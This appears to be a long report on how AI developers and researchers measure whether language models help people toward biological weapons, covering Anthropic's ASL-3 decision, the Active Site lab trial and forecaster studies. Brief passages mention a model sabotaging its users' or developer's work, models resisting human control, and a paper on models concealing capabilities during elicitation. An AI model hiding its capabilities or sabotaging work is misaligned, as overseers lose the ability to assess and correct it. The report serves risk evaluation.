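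The model's score of 83 per cent on one virology task was above the line for ruling it in, but Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold. The score is the best of five attempts, and a novice who can't tell which attempt is right would not reliably pick the best one. Anthropic made this argument about another of its biology tests, where it preferred the average score because an adversary could not check the answers. In addition, most of the improvement on the virology task was in designing genetic sequences on a computer, not in writing laboratory protocols.

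Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte, a consultancy, also questioned the model for three days. They reported substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a biological weapon, but the model made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

### The planning trial

The planning trial came closest to the situation the threshold describes. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards and its research tools. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

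The control group averaged 25 per cent, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42 per cent and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent. Anthropic reports the uplift, which is each group's score divided by the control group's, as 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Claude Opus 4. All the participants made critical errors, so none of their plans would have worked as written.

The uplift of 2.53 was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, so the added risk counted as acceptable, but the company decided the result was too close to rule ASL-3 out. That caution was reasonable because the scores were so uncertain. Anthropic gives the control group's average as 25 per cent, plus or minus 13 points. If the true figure was 12 per cent, the assisted group's 63 per cent would be an uplift of 5.25, enough for a significant added risk. If it was 38 per cent, the uplift would be only 1.66. With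 so few participants, a handful of skilled web searchers in the control group can move the result into a different risk category.

Unlike the RAND study, Anthropic's trial found that people wrote much better plans with a model. Anthropic later presented this as an update to the earlier result, since models had improved greatly between late 2023 and mid-2025. But the two studies also used different rubrics, models and participants, and the participants in Anthropic's trial faced no refusals. Better models probably explain part of the difference, but the comparison can't show how much.

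Ho and Berg, in their review for Epoch AI, objected that outsiders could not check the scoring. Anthropic published neither the rubric nor the reasoning behind its thresholds of 2.8 and 5. The upper threshold is puzzling because five times the control group's 25 per cent is 125 per cent. If the scale ends at 100, no model could have reached it in this trial. Anthropic's alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, has the same problem if it means the difference between the two groups' scores, since 25 plus 80 is 105.

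Without the rubric, 63 per cent is also hard to interpret. If a rubric gave up to ten points for each of ten steps, a plan with nine perfect steps and one that can't work would score 90 and still fail, while a plan with ten mediocre steps might score 50 and fail less badly. The average score matters less than the number of people who get every essential step right, which was zero in this trial.

Anthropic says that it shares its full assessment with the outside organisations that test its models, so some outsiders can examine the parts that the public can't see. Published trials with people were rare. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, credits Anthropic with one trial and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the other three with none. (OpenAI's GPT-4 study isn't on the list, presumably because it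 was about an older model.)

Ho and Berg still considered the precaution largely justified. This is reasonable because an opaque test is a poor basis for declaring a model safe, and a precaution requires only that the danger remain a serious possibility.

### Why Anthropic took the precaution

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two reasons for the decision besides the planning trial: Claude Opus 4 was clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 at some of the proxy tasks, and some outside testers said that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tried. The company added that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to establish which side it is on. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*) that the model was too close to rule the risk out, but that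 the company was not claiming to know it was risky.

The plan also predated the test results. After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, Anthropic decided that its next most advanced model would get stronger protection even if nobody had established by then that it was necessary. It wanted the safeguards ready before they were required, and it expected the first version to need fixing. The tests of Claude Opus 4 therefore confirmed a decision the company had largely made already. Very low scores might have changed its mind, but they were unlikely after the upward trend in the previous model.

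Claude Sonnet 4 is a better example of a decision that depended on scores. Anthropic released it on the same day as Claude Opus 4 but under ASL-2, because its results were clearly lower and the company felt it could rule out ASL-3.

One part of ASL-3 protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. The other makes the model harder to misuse, mainly through classifiers, which are separate AI models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of content, initially only about biological weapons. Anthropic also monitors conversations after the fact, pays people who report ways around the classifiers and exempts vetted institutions whose legitimate work the classifiers would otherwise block.

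The experts Anthropic consulted expected a model to contribute to the threat mainly through repeated help with a long and failure-prone process. Anthropic therefore focused the design on universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden questions. It was less concerned about someone extracting a single fact that is easy to find elsewhere.

Anthropic sent each model tens of thousands of plainly harmful requests on subjects ranging from fraud-like influence campaigns to violence. In this static test, Claude Opus 4 responded harmlessly 98.43 per cent of the time without the ASL-3 safeguards and 98.76 per cent of the time with them. The safeguards blocked every harmful answer to the biology requests, but the overall figure barely changed because most of the requests were about subjects that the classifiers didn't cover.

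The precaution had drawbacks, since classifiers take extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate scientists. Anthropic called the decision provisional and said it might return the model to ASL-2 if further testing showed that the safeguards were unnecessary.

### ChatGPT Agent and the Gemini models

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for its user. The company treated it as High in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, the level it defines for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence the model could do this, but had chosen to take precautions. It did the same with GPT-5 in August.

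The High level covers roughly the same danger as Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold, and the two companies reasoned in almost the same way. Each applied the safeguards for its threshold without establishing that its model had reached it. OpenAI's product also had the kind of tools the company had left out of its GPT-4 study. OpenAI had warned in 2024 that such tools could make a model considerably more useful for the tasks it was testing, so a null result for a chatbot without web access was not good evidence about an agent with web access.

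Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework deals with the same uncertainty by setting two thresholds. A model at the higher one, the critical capability level, could contribute to severe harm without further safeguards. Reaching the lower alert threshold means a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not, in Google's judgement, the critical level. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards. In August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer on a problem, reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons.

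When a result was unclear, Anthropic and OpenAI applied the safeguards that a dangerous model would need. Google DeepMind instead responds to an alert with more testing and preparation, which wastes less effort if the model turns out to be harmless. But this works only if the later tests can show whether the model is dangerous, and Anthropic's experience with Claude Opus 4 suggests that they may not. A model could then remain between the two thresholds for a long time while people are using it.

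### How the policies changed

Anthropic has revised its policy most visibly. According to its public record of the changes (Anthropic, 2026), version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, the month Claude Opus 4 came out. Version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protecting a model's weights against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. The standard had previously excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and working for a state. The company described the revision as minor.

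By early 2026, Anthropic was also having trouble ruling out that its models had crossed a threshold outside biology, the one for automating AI research. In February it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that confident answers were becoming harder to reach and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the work of its users or of Anthropic.

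Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. The old policy had committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The new one separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The reason given in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, is that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

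The new policy relies less on thresholds with prescribed tests and more on written arguments. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports, in which it assesses its models' capabilities, the likely threats and the safeguards together, and it aims to have independent experts review the reports. It recommends that every developer in the industry make "a strong argument" that its models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic admits that this approach is more flexible but less precise, because companies may disagree about what counts as a good argument.

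Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements had been distorting Anthropic's safety work. He also says he doesn't believe current models pose a high catastrophic risk, and that the change was not a response to one. GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave commitments in place that it wouldn't follow, but said the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic applied the policy and how its competitors reacted.

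Anthropic has made its 2025 precaution permanent for known kinds of biological weapons, promising to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. The corresponding threshold now covers only chemical and biological weapons, and no longer radiological and nuclear ones.

OpenAI has kept its High and Critical levels, and the Critical level became important in cybersecurity in 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. Google DeepMind extended its framework in September 2025. It added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation, which means using a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour in dangerous ways, and expanded its coverage of models that might resist human control.

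On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. The company presented the decision as depending on whether its protections were ready, which no capability score can measure.

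### What later scores can still decide

A test can affect a decision only if some possible result would change it. In May 2025 further tests could still do that, at least on paper, because Anthropic said it might remove the ASL-3 safeguards depending on what they showed. Under the 2026 policy, it intends to keep them. Its next leading model will get at least the protections that Claude Opus 4 had, whether it scores 50 or 90 per cent on the VCT. Another high score on a static test therefore has very little effect on decisions about the most capable models and known biological weapons.

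A company that has already accepted the safeguards as a precaution also has less incentive to find out whether they were necessary. A larger and more realistic trial is expensive, and the company gains little from learning that it could have done without them. Scientists whose legitimate questions the classifiers block would gain more, as would governments deciding whether to require such safeguards of every company.

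A fixed test that is too easy for larger models can still be useful for weaker ones, because a low score can help rule out the risk. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 without the ASL-3 safeguards because it could rule the risk out, and in September 2025 it was still applying its classifiers only to the Claude Opus 4 family. Small, cheap models are improving too, so developers will have to keep deciding when one needs the same protection.

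Capability results also affect how good the safeguards have to be. Suppose one determined user in a thousand gets past the classifiers. This may be tolerable if the model is of little use to a novice, but it may not be if the model can guide a novice through the whole process. The company would apply ASL-3 in both cases but would have reason to spend far more on safeguards for the more capable model.

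In May 2025, Anthropic also had to rule out a higher threshold, ASL-4. It was confident that Claude Opus 4 was well below it, but the tests behind this judgement were less developed than those for ASL-3. One was a set of questions about creative ways of engineering harmless organisms. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.45 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.41, a difference well within the margin of error. Nobody knew what score would be dangerous, and the test had no human baseline, although its makers at SecureBio guessed that experts would score about 0.10.

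Anthropic treated the comparison with the previous model as weak evidence that little had changed, and warned that this method can miss a gradual rise. If each of ten successive models scores 0.04 more than the last, no single increase looks alarming, but the total is 0.4. The models scored clearly below the threshold on four of six computational biology tasks. But on some tasks, a model could do well by finding the answer in published papers, which is little evidence of whether it could help design something new.

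Anthropic has since changed this threshold as well. Under the 2026 policy, a model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist to develop a new weapon capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic estimates that there are hundreds of such specialists. SecureBio needed 68 virologists to write the VCT, and anyone building a comparable test for the new threshold would have to recruit question writers, reviewers and human baseline participants from a much smaller group than virologists as a whole.

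## The Active Site trial: benchmark scores against laboratory results

In Anthropic's planning trial, people wrote plans that nobody tried to carry out. In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory. Half could use the leading AI models, and half had only the internet. The best of those models had outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on the VCT, but the novices who used the models completed the main tasks no more often than those with only the internet.

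### How the trial worked

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited people around Boston with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Everyone had already taken the same four-hour course on using language models.

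The AI group could use the internet and any leading model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers. The internet group had search engines, videos and online textbooks, but network filters blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Four people in this group admitted using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change any conclusion.

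Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. For safety, the trial used a virus that can't replicate by itself. The three core tasks were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The other two were a warm-up in measuring liquids and an extra task in measuring RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to choose their supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully stocked laboratory, unlike in the trial that Righetti, one of the two senior authors, had proposed in 2024.

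Hong and colleagues took several precautions against bias. Before the trial began, they registered the main outcome, completion of all three core tasks, which kept them from choosing a more striking measure afterwards. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from. The researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial, but before they learned who had been in which group.

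### More progress, but no more completions

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about three times in four. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also gives the success rates for each task:

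| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extra) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where people with AI succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, 80 per cent of those with AI succeeded, against 62.5 per cent of those without, and this difference was significant. But researchers who compare several tasks, then repeat the comparisons in a subset of participants, will sometimes get a significant result by chance.

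Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and found that 21 of the steps were each completed by more people in the AI group than in the other group. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because each task's steps come in order, so an early lead can show up again at every later step. A statistical model of how far people got gave an 81 to 96 per cent probability that AI helped, depending on the task. People with AI probably got further, but most still didn't finish.

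To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). AI might therefore make success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely, although the estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5 per cent. They decided on this analysis after the trial, so it carries less weight than the outcome they had registered in advance.

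### Why nine completions settle so little

For the core tasks, the AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. These limits correspond to AI lowering a completion rate of 6.6 per cent to less than 2 per cent or raising it to about 17 per cent.

The range is so wide because only nine people finished. If two more people had finished with AI and two fewer without it, the rates would have been 7.8 and 3.9 per cent, which would have suggested that AI doubles a novice's chances. Active Site also notes that one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

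The table's percentages for virus production correspond to 14 people in the AI group and nine in the internet group. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt this task. Only four of the 14 also completed the cloning task, compared with five of the nine. The AI group had more successes at virus production and almost as many at cloning, but they were spread across more people, so fewer people completed both tasks.

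With ten times as many people in each group and the same completion rates, the confidence interval would have narrowed to about 0.53 to 1.18, ruling out even a 20 per cent improvement. Active Site had expected its trial to be large enough because it assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would finish. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

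The trial is more informative about how many novices succeed than about how much AI helps them. With four successes among 77 people, the true completion rate for novices with AI is unlikely to exceed about 13 per cent under these conditions. This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 could not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence against AI doubling a small number of successes, which could still matter if millions of people have the model.

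### What forecasters expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they came out: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks.

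Both forecasts were too high, and the one for the AI group was far above the range consistent with the trial's results. The ratio between them, 2.25, is within the confidence interval, so the forecasters may have been less wrong about AI's relative effect than about how hard novices would find the work.

Virologists made the largest errors, with median forecasts of 30 per cent completion without AI and 40 per cent with it. They seem to have underestimated how hard their own work is for beginners. But they also expected a smaller relative benefit from AI than the others did, and their figure of about 1.3 times is close to the pooled estimate of 1.42. Superforecasters came closest to the actual completion rates, with forecasts of 8 and 16 per cent, but they expected AI to double the number of successes. These comparisons are rough because there were only 17 virologists.

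Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how likely people were to cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters took a second survey after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six of them lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. When asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25 per cent succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, they put the risk at 0.7 per cent.

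The forecasters did not expect such a result soon. The median forecast for the AI group was 7 per cent for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11 per cent for one in 2030. These forecasts predate a November 2026 reanalysis of the trial, which suggests that newer models could help novices more.

### A fourfold gain at the computer

In the same month as Active Site's results, a second study of novices appeared to show the opposite. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people up to 13 hours to solve biology problems at a computer. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87).

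The problems came from eight sets, including the VCT and LAB-Bench, and participants could use several models and compare their answers. Experts without AI had also attempted four of the sets, and novices with AI outscored them on three of those. Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed, even though the models had safeguards. That figure covers only people's experience with these questions, many of which concern ordinary laboratory methods, so it can't replace a safeguard test.

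The study was small. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people with scientific training and programming skills did the long computational tasks, usually one task each. A few participants recognised questions whose answers were available online. Everyone also knew whether they had AI, which could have affected how hard they tried.

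*Novice Uplift?*, a critique of the study, points out that accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to 17 per cent. (These figures give a ratio of 3.4, so the published 4.16 probably reflects some statistical adjustment.) Despite this large relative gain, novices with AI still got most of the questions wrong. The critique adds that the results were noisiest on the task most directly connected with dangerous uses.

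The two studies are compatible, although they used largely the same models. One reason is that a person at a computer can copy the model's answer. On many of the question sets, models working alone did better than novices who had their help, so those novices would have scored higher by submitting the model's answers unchanged. Copying is not an option in a laboratory, where somebody has to understand the model's instructions and carry them out.

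Time probably matters too. Suppose that after an hour, five out of 100 people using the internet have found a workable plan, compared with 20 out of 100 using AI, a fourfold difference. After eight weeks, the numbers are 60 and 70. If one in ten of those people can also carry out the plan, six succeed without AI and seven with it. These numbers are invented, but the trial found a similar pattern in cell culture, where AI affected how soon people succeeded more than how many did. A static test with a time limit may mostly measure how much faster people work with AI.

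A head start could still be valuable to someone with little time or patience. Participants in the trial received hourly pay and a bonus for completing it, and 84 per cent attended almost every session. Without early help, someone working alone might give up after a week of failures, but the trial was not designed to measure whether such help would keep them going.

### Wrong advice from the models

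People in the AI group averaged 23 prompts a day, yet both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI became less confident that it was useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not have known how to get good answers from the models. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though a photograph could have helped a model diagnose a problem. But people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, the only task with enough successes for such a comparison, so more practice with the same tools might not have helped much.

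In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, published a different explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They used participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models to reconstruct what had happened in the cloning task. Before doing any work by hand, participants had to choose which materials to combine and by what method. That problem can be solved entirely on a computer, so the models should have been good at it.

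Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials. According to the notebooks, 27 of these 60 used a wrong combination in their final attempt and another four used an unsuitable method, which left 29 with a design that could have worked. Only 12 people completed the task. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 requests as correct, which made it look as if a lack of manual skill had stopped almost everyone else, but many of those 56 people had requested a mixture of right and wrong materials.

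Of the 65 people who failed the cloning task, 17 never requested materials, 31 used a design that could not work, and 17 had a workable design but did not get it to work in the laboratory. The success rate was 21 per cent in the original analysis (12 of the 56 people with the right materials) and 41 per cent in the reanalysis (12 of the 29 people with a workable design).

If 41 per cent of all 60 people who requested materials had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. This estimate is optimistic, because the people who got the design right were probably more careful or better informed than the rest, and might have done better in the laboratory too. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore say that the success rate at the hands-on step could be "as high as" 41 per cent.

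They found that the 2026 models no longer make several of the 2025 models' serious mistakes and cope much better with badly written prompts. They conclude that a new trial with current models could find more uplift. This is plausible, but it is a prediction based on the quality of the advice, and nobody tested the better advice on a new group of novices. Cloning was only one of the core tasks, and fewer than one in five people in either group succeeded at virus production.

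The reanalysis suggests that manual skill doesn't fully explain the gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results. The models scored high on written tests, and Active Site had chosen them partly for their results on questions about cloning. They still gave many novices bad advice on a problem that required no manual work. Experts write benchmark questions in precise terms and include the information needed to answer them. A novice may leave out an essential detail and then fail to notice that the answer is wrong. A static test could include this difficulty by using real novices' questions, including their mistakes.

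### The tacit-knowledge objection

Sceptics who see physical work as the main obstacle to making a biological weapon conclude that static tests overstate the risk. They argue that novices lack the tacit knowledge that laboratory work requires, and that a chatbot cannot replace the practice needed to gain it.

The trial offers considerable support for this view. More than half of the people who had a workable design for the cloning task still failed at it. Participants also had an easier job than a real attacker would. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let people practise the tasks separately rather than as one complete process, so success at all three core tasks would not have shown that someone could set up a laboratory and make a dangerous virus.

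In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an article for SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) object that the term “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days under supervision or weeks alone, and can learn to follow a procedure in the right order and recognise common failures in weeks to months, but needs years to learn to diagnose a new kind of failure. They argue that the simplest ways to misuse biology require only the basic skills, so the years it takes to become an expert offer less protection than they seem to.

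American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year enter an international competition in engineering biological systems. Laboratory skills are therefore common, but most of those students had teachers to correct them, and the participants in Active Site's trial did not.

The trial also gave mixed evidence on whether people need a mentor to learn manual laboratory skills. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture without a mentor or AI, many more than the researchers had expected. Cell culture is a standard example of a task that people have to learn from a mentor, because it requires careful handling and judging the condition of cells by eye. But few people in either group succeeded at the other core tasks in the 156 hours they had. Some manual skills may be easy to learn alone, while a long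 process that combines many of them remains difficult.

Sceptics and their critics also disagree about what AI could change. Video may remain better than text for showing someone how to hold an instrument. Working out why an experiment failed is closer to what the VCT measures, and models already score well on that test. If being unable to diagnose problems stops more people than clumsiness does, better models could make a larger difference than the trial suggests. Researchers cannot separate these causes using success rates alone, so they would have to examine each failed attempt, as the reanalysis did for part of one task.

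### Trials with trained biologists

The trial may also understate the risk because its participants were beginners. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* predicts that the first people to cause serious harm with AI will be those who were already almost capable of it and got a little help. Such people could ask a model better questions than beginners could and notice more of its mistakes.

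For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic tested models with biologists who had PhDs but no background in weapons or defence. The biologists had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each procedure against a 96-point rubric that included 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

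The 12 people who used Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for ten who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. They also wrote significantly better procedures than six people who had only the internet. But nobody wrote a complete procedure, and the best one had two critical failures. Anthropic had said in advance that it would consider the result notable only if the average fell below 1.8.

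Comparisons between such small groups are uncertain. In an earlier trial, people with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than people with the newer Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 may be worse at this task, but differences between participants or conditions could also explain the result. For example, the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the other groups had three.

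Anthropic also had Claude Mythos Preview write five procedures with no human participant. These had 4.0 critical failures on average, about the same as the procedures the model wrote with a biologist. In Zhang and Knight's study of novices, models working alone also often matched or beat people who used them. The biologists added little to what the model could write by itself, despite their years of training. That training would probably matter more in a laboratory, where they could try a procedure and correct its mistakes.

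Anthropic ran another exercise for a later model, Claude Mythos 5. Six pairs, each with a PhD biologist and a skilled language-model user, designed strategies to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant diseases. Two of the three pairs without a specialist produced better strategies than any pair with one. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that the model made up for the difference in specialist knowledge, and calls it the strongest evidence from any single evaluation that the model might be approaching the company's higher threshold, for novel weapons.

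The exercise had no group without AI, so the amount of uplift depends on an estimate. Expert graders thought that people without AI would have needed 40 to 95 working days to produce what the pairs produced in 16 hours. The ranking is also weak evidence by itself. If specialist knowledge made no difference, at least two of the three non-specialist pairs would still beat every specialist pair one time in five. The result is consistent with Anthropic's interpretation, but six pairs are too few to show that specialists had no advantage.

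On the static tests, however, Claude Mythos 5 did no better than its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview. It scored 56 per cent on the VCT, against 57 per cent for the earlier model. On two long virology tasks that the model completes alone, it scored 77 and 91 per cent, down from 81 and 94. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that left out small steps the rubric rewards. An outside panel from Deloitte judged the newer model more capable overall, a difference the static scores did not show.

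Experts still found serious weaknesses in Claude Mythos 5. It chose complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, and it sometimes identified a flaw in a request but carried it out anyway. In a separate exercise, five teams of non-experts planned biological attacks with its help. They said it helped least with acquiring and producing the agent, the stages with the most physical work, and all of their plans had critical gaps.

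Another test suggests why a trained user might get more out of a model than a novice. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a benchmark from the company Gamow Labs that is unrelated to LAB-Bench, uses 20 decisions from real laboratory records. Models had to read the earlier results and choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. An experienced biologist might be able to give such a hint, but a novice would probably not know that the model needed one.

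All the expert exercises described here ended with a document or an answer on a screen. They show that models can help trained people plan, and Active Site's trial shows that a plan is often not enough. A laboratory trial with trained biologists would combine expert participants with laboratory work, but it would be harder to run. In an essay on the lessons of Active Site's trial, published by METR, Righetti notes that experts are harder to recruit than novices, that success is harder to define when the task is new research, and that dangerous subjects need closer oversight. He wants researchers to start testing designs for such trials now.

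### Using trials to check benchmarks

SecureBio ranks the evidence about biological risk from AI in four tiers, starting with the weakest:

| Kind of evidence | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical arguments | Cheap, and good enough to get research started | Do not persuade sceptics |
| Benchmarks and other tests of the model | Easy to repeat on every new model, and can help rule out a danger | Unclear connection with real harm |
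| Real-world uplift trials | Direct evidence of whether people do better with AI | Slow and expensive, and a badly chosen design can miss a real effect |
| Actual incidents and near misses | The most conclusive evidence | Come too late, and AI's contribution may be hard to prove |

A study in a higher tier is not always better than one in a lower tier. SecureBio considers a trial with ten friends in a rented laboratory hardly better than an anecdote, and says that Active Site's is the only uplift trial so far that is large enough. Even that trial had too few completions to measure a moderate effect. A well-made test of the model can therefore be more informative than a small trial, if it includes the problems on which people get stuck.

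Cost partly explains the reliance on static tests. SecureBio estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that a trial large enough to be reliable costs millions. But according to Righetti, Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. He considers skilled staff a bigger constraint than money, because the trial needed four people working full-time for more than a year.

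Time is harder to save, and a company can't wait for a trial of this kind before every release. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while Active Site's participants needed eight weeks in the laboratory alone. And the result of an old trial may not apply to a new model. Four new leading models came out during the trial, and by the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, the models they had tested were no longer the best available.

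Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that companies run on every model between trials. SecureBio proposes a similar approach, called "correlates of uplift". Researchers would identify where a model helped or misled people in a trial, then look for test questions that measure the same abilities. If a new model does much better on those questions, it may also help people more in the laboratory. The reanalysis of the cloning task is an early example, because it identified specific wrong advice that researchers can easily look for in later models.

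Such a test would still need validation. The 2026 models avoid mistakes that misled novices in 2025, but people who get past that point may fail at the next one. Only another trial can show whether people complete more work with models that score higher on the new questions. If the questions predict the results of two or three trials with different models, developers will have more reason to trust them than most current benchmarks.

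Righetti adds that his plan works only when a company can undo a release. If a trial shows that a model on the company's own servers is more dangerous than expected, the company can strengthen the safeguards, so a few months of higher risk may be tolerable. It can't strengthen them this way for an open-weight model. He also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows a need for them, because good classifiers take months to build.

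## Two studies of what a determined adversary could add to a model

The novices in Active Site's trial used AI models as their developers had built them. Someone with more skill or money could first try to make a model better at harmful work, and two studies from 2025 estimated how much they might gain. OpenAI modified one of its gpt-oss models to test this before releasing the models for anyone to download. Researchers at Princeton University measured how far a hypothetical hacker with a small computing budget could raise a model's score. Both studies respond to the worry that other people may be able to get more from a model than its developer's tests show.

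### The lower-bound argument

Barnett and Thiergart set out the general argument in 2024. If a model solves a task in a test, the testers know that it can solve tasks of that kind, but if it fails, they know only that it failed under the conditions they tried. It might have succeeded with better tools or instructions, and testers cannot reliably tell whether they have seen its best performance. Nobody can therefore say how much more an attacker with more time, money or skill might get out of the model.

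GPT-4 Turbo's first score on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2 was far below what the model could achieve. It exploited 5 per cent of the examples of one common type of software flaw. After a Google project gave it better supporting software, it exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

The argument has three premises: passing a test proves that a model has a capability, failing it does not prove that the capability is absent, and someone else may get better results from the model than the testers did.

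A model that passes a test has proven its capability only on that kind of task. Its score is a lower bound on what it can do with similar questions, but Active Site's trial suggests that the score may greatly overestimate what a person can do with the model.

How much a model's failure on a capability test proves depends on how thoroughly testers tried to elicit the capability. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) accepts that a developer has a better case for a model's safety if even intensive training fails to bring out a dangerous capability, but adds that a model could recognise such an attempt and conceal what it can do. Even if a model conceals nothing, testers can try only the methods they know.

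For this reason, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers report test results as lower bounds on a model's capabilities and disclose how they obtained those results. *Frontier Lag* (2026) goes further, treating a capability claim without these details as a claim about the test set-up rather than the model.

### Can developers outdo attackers?

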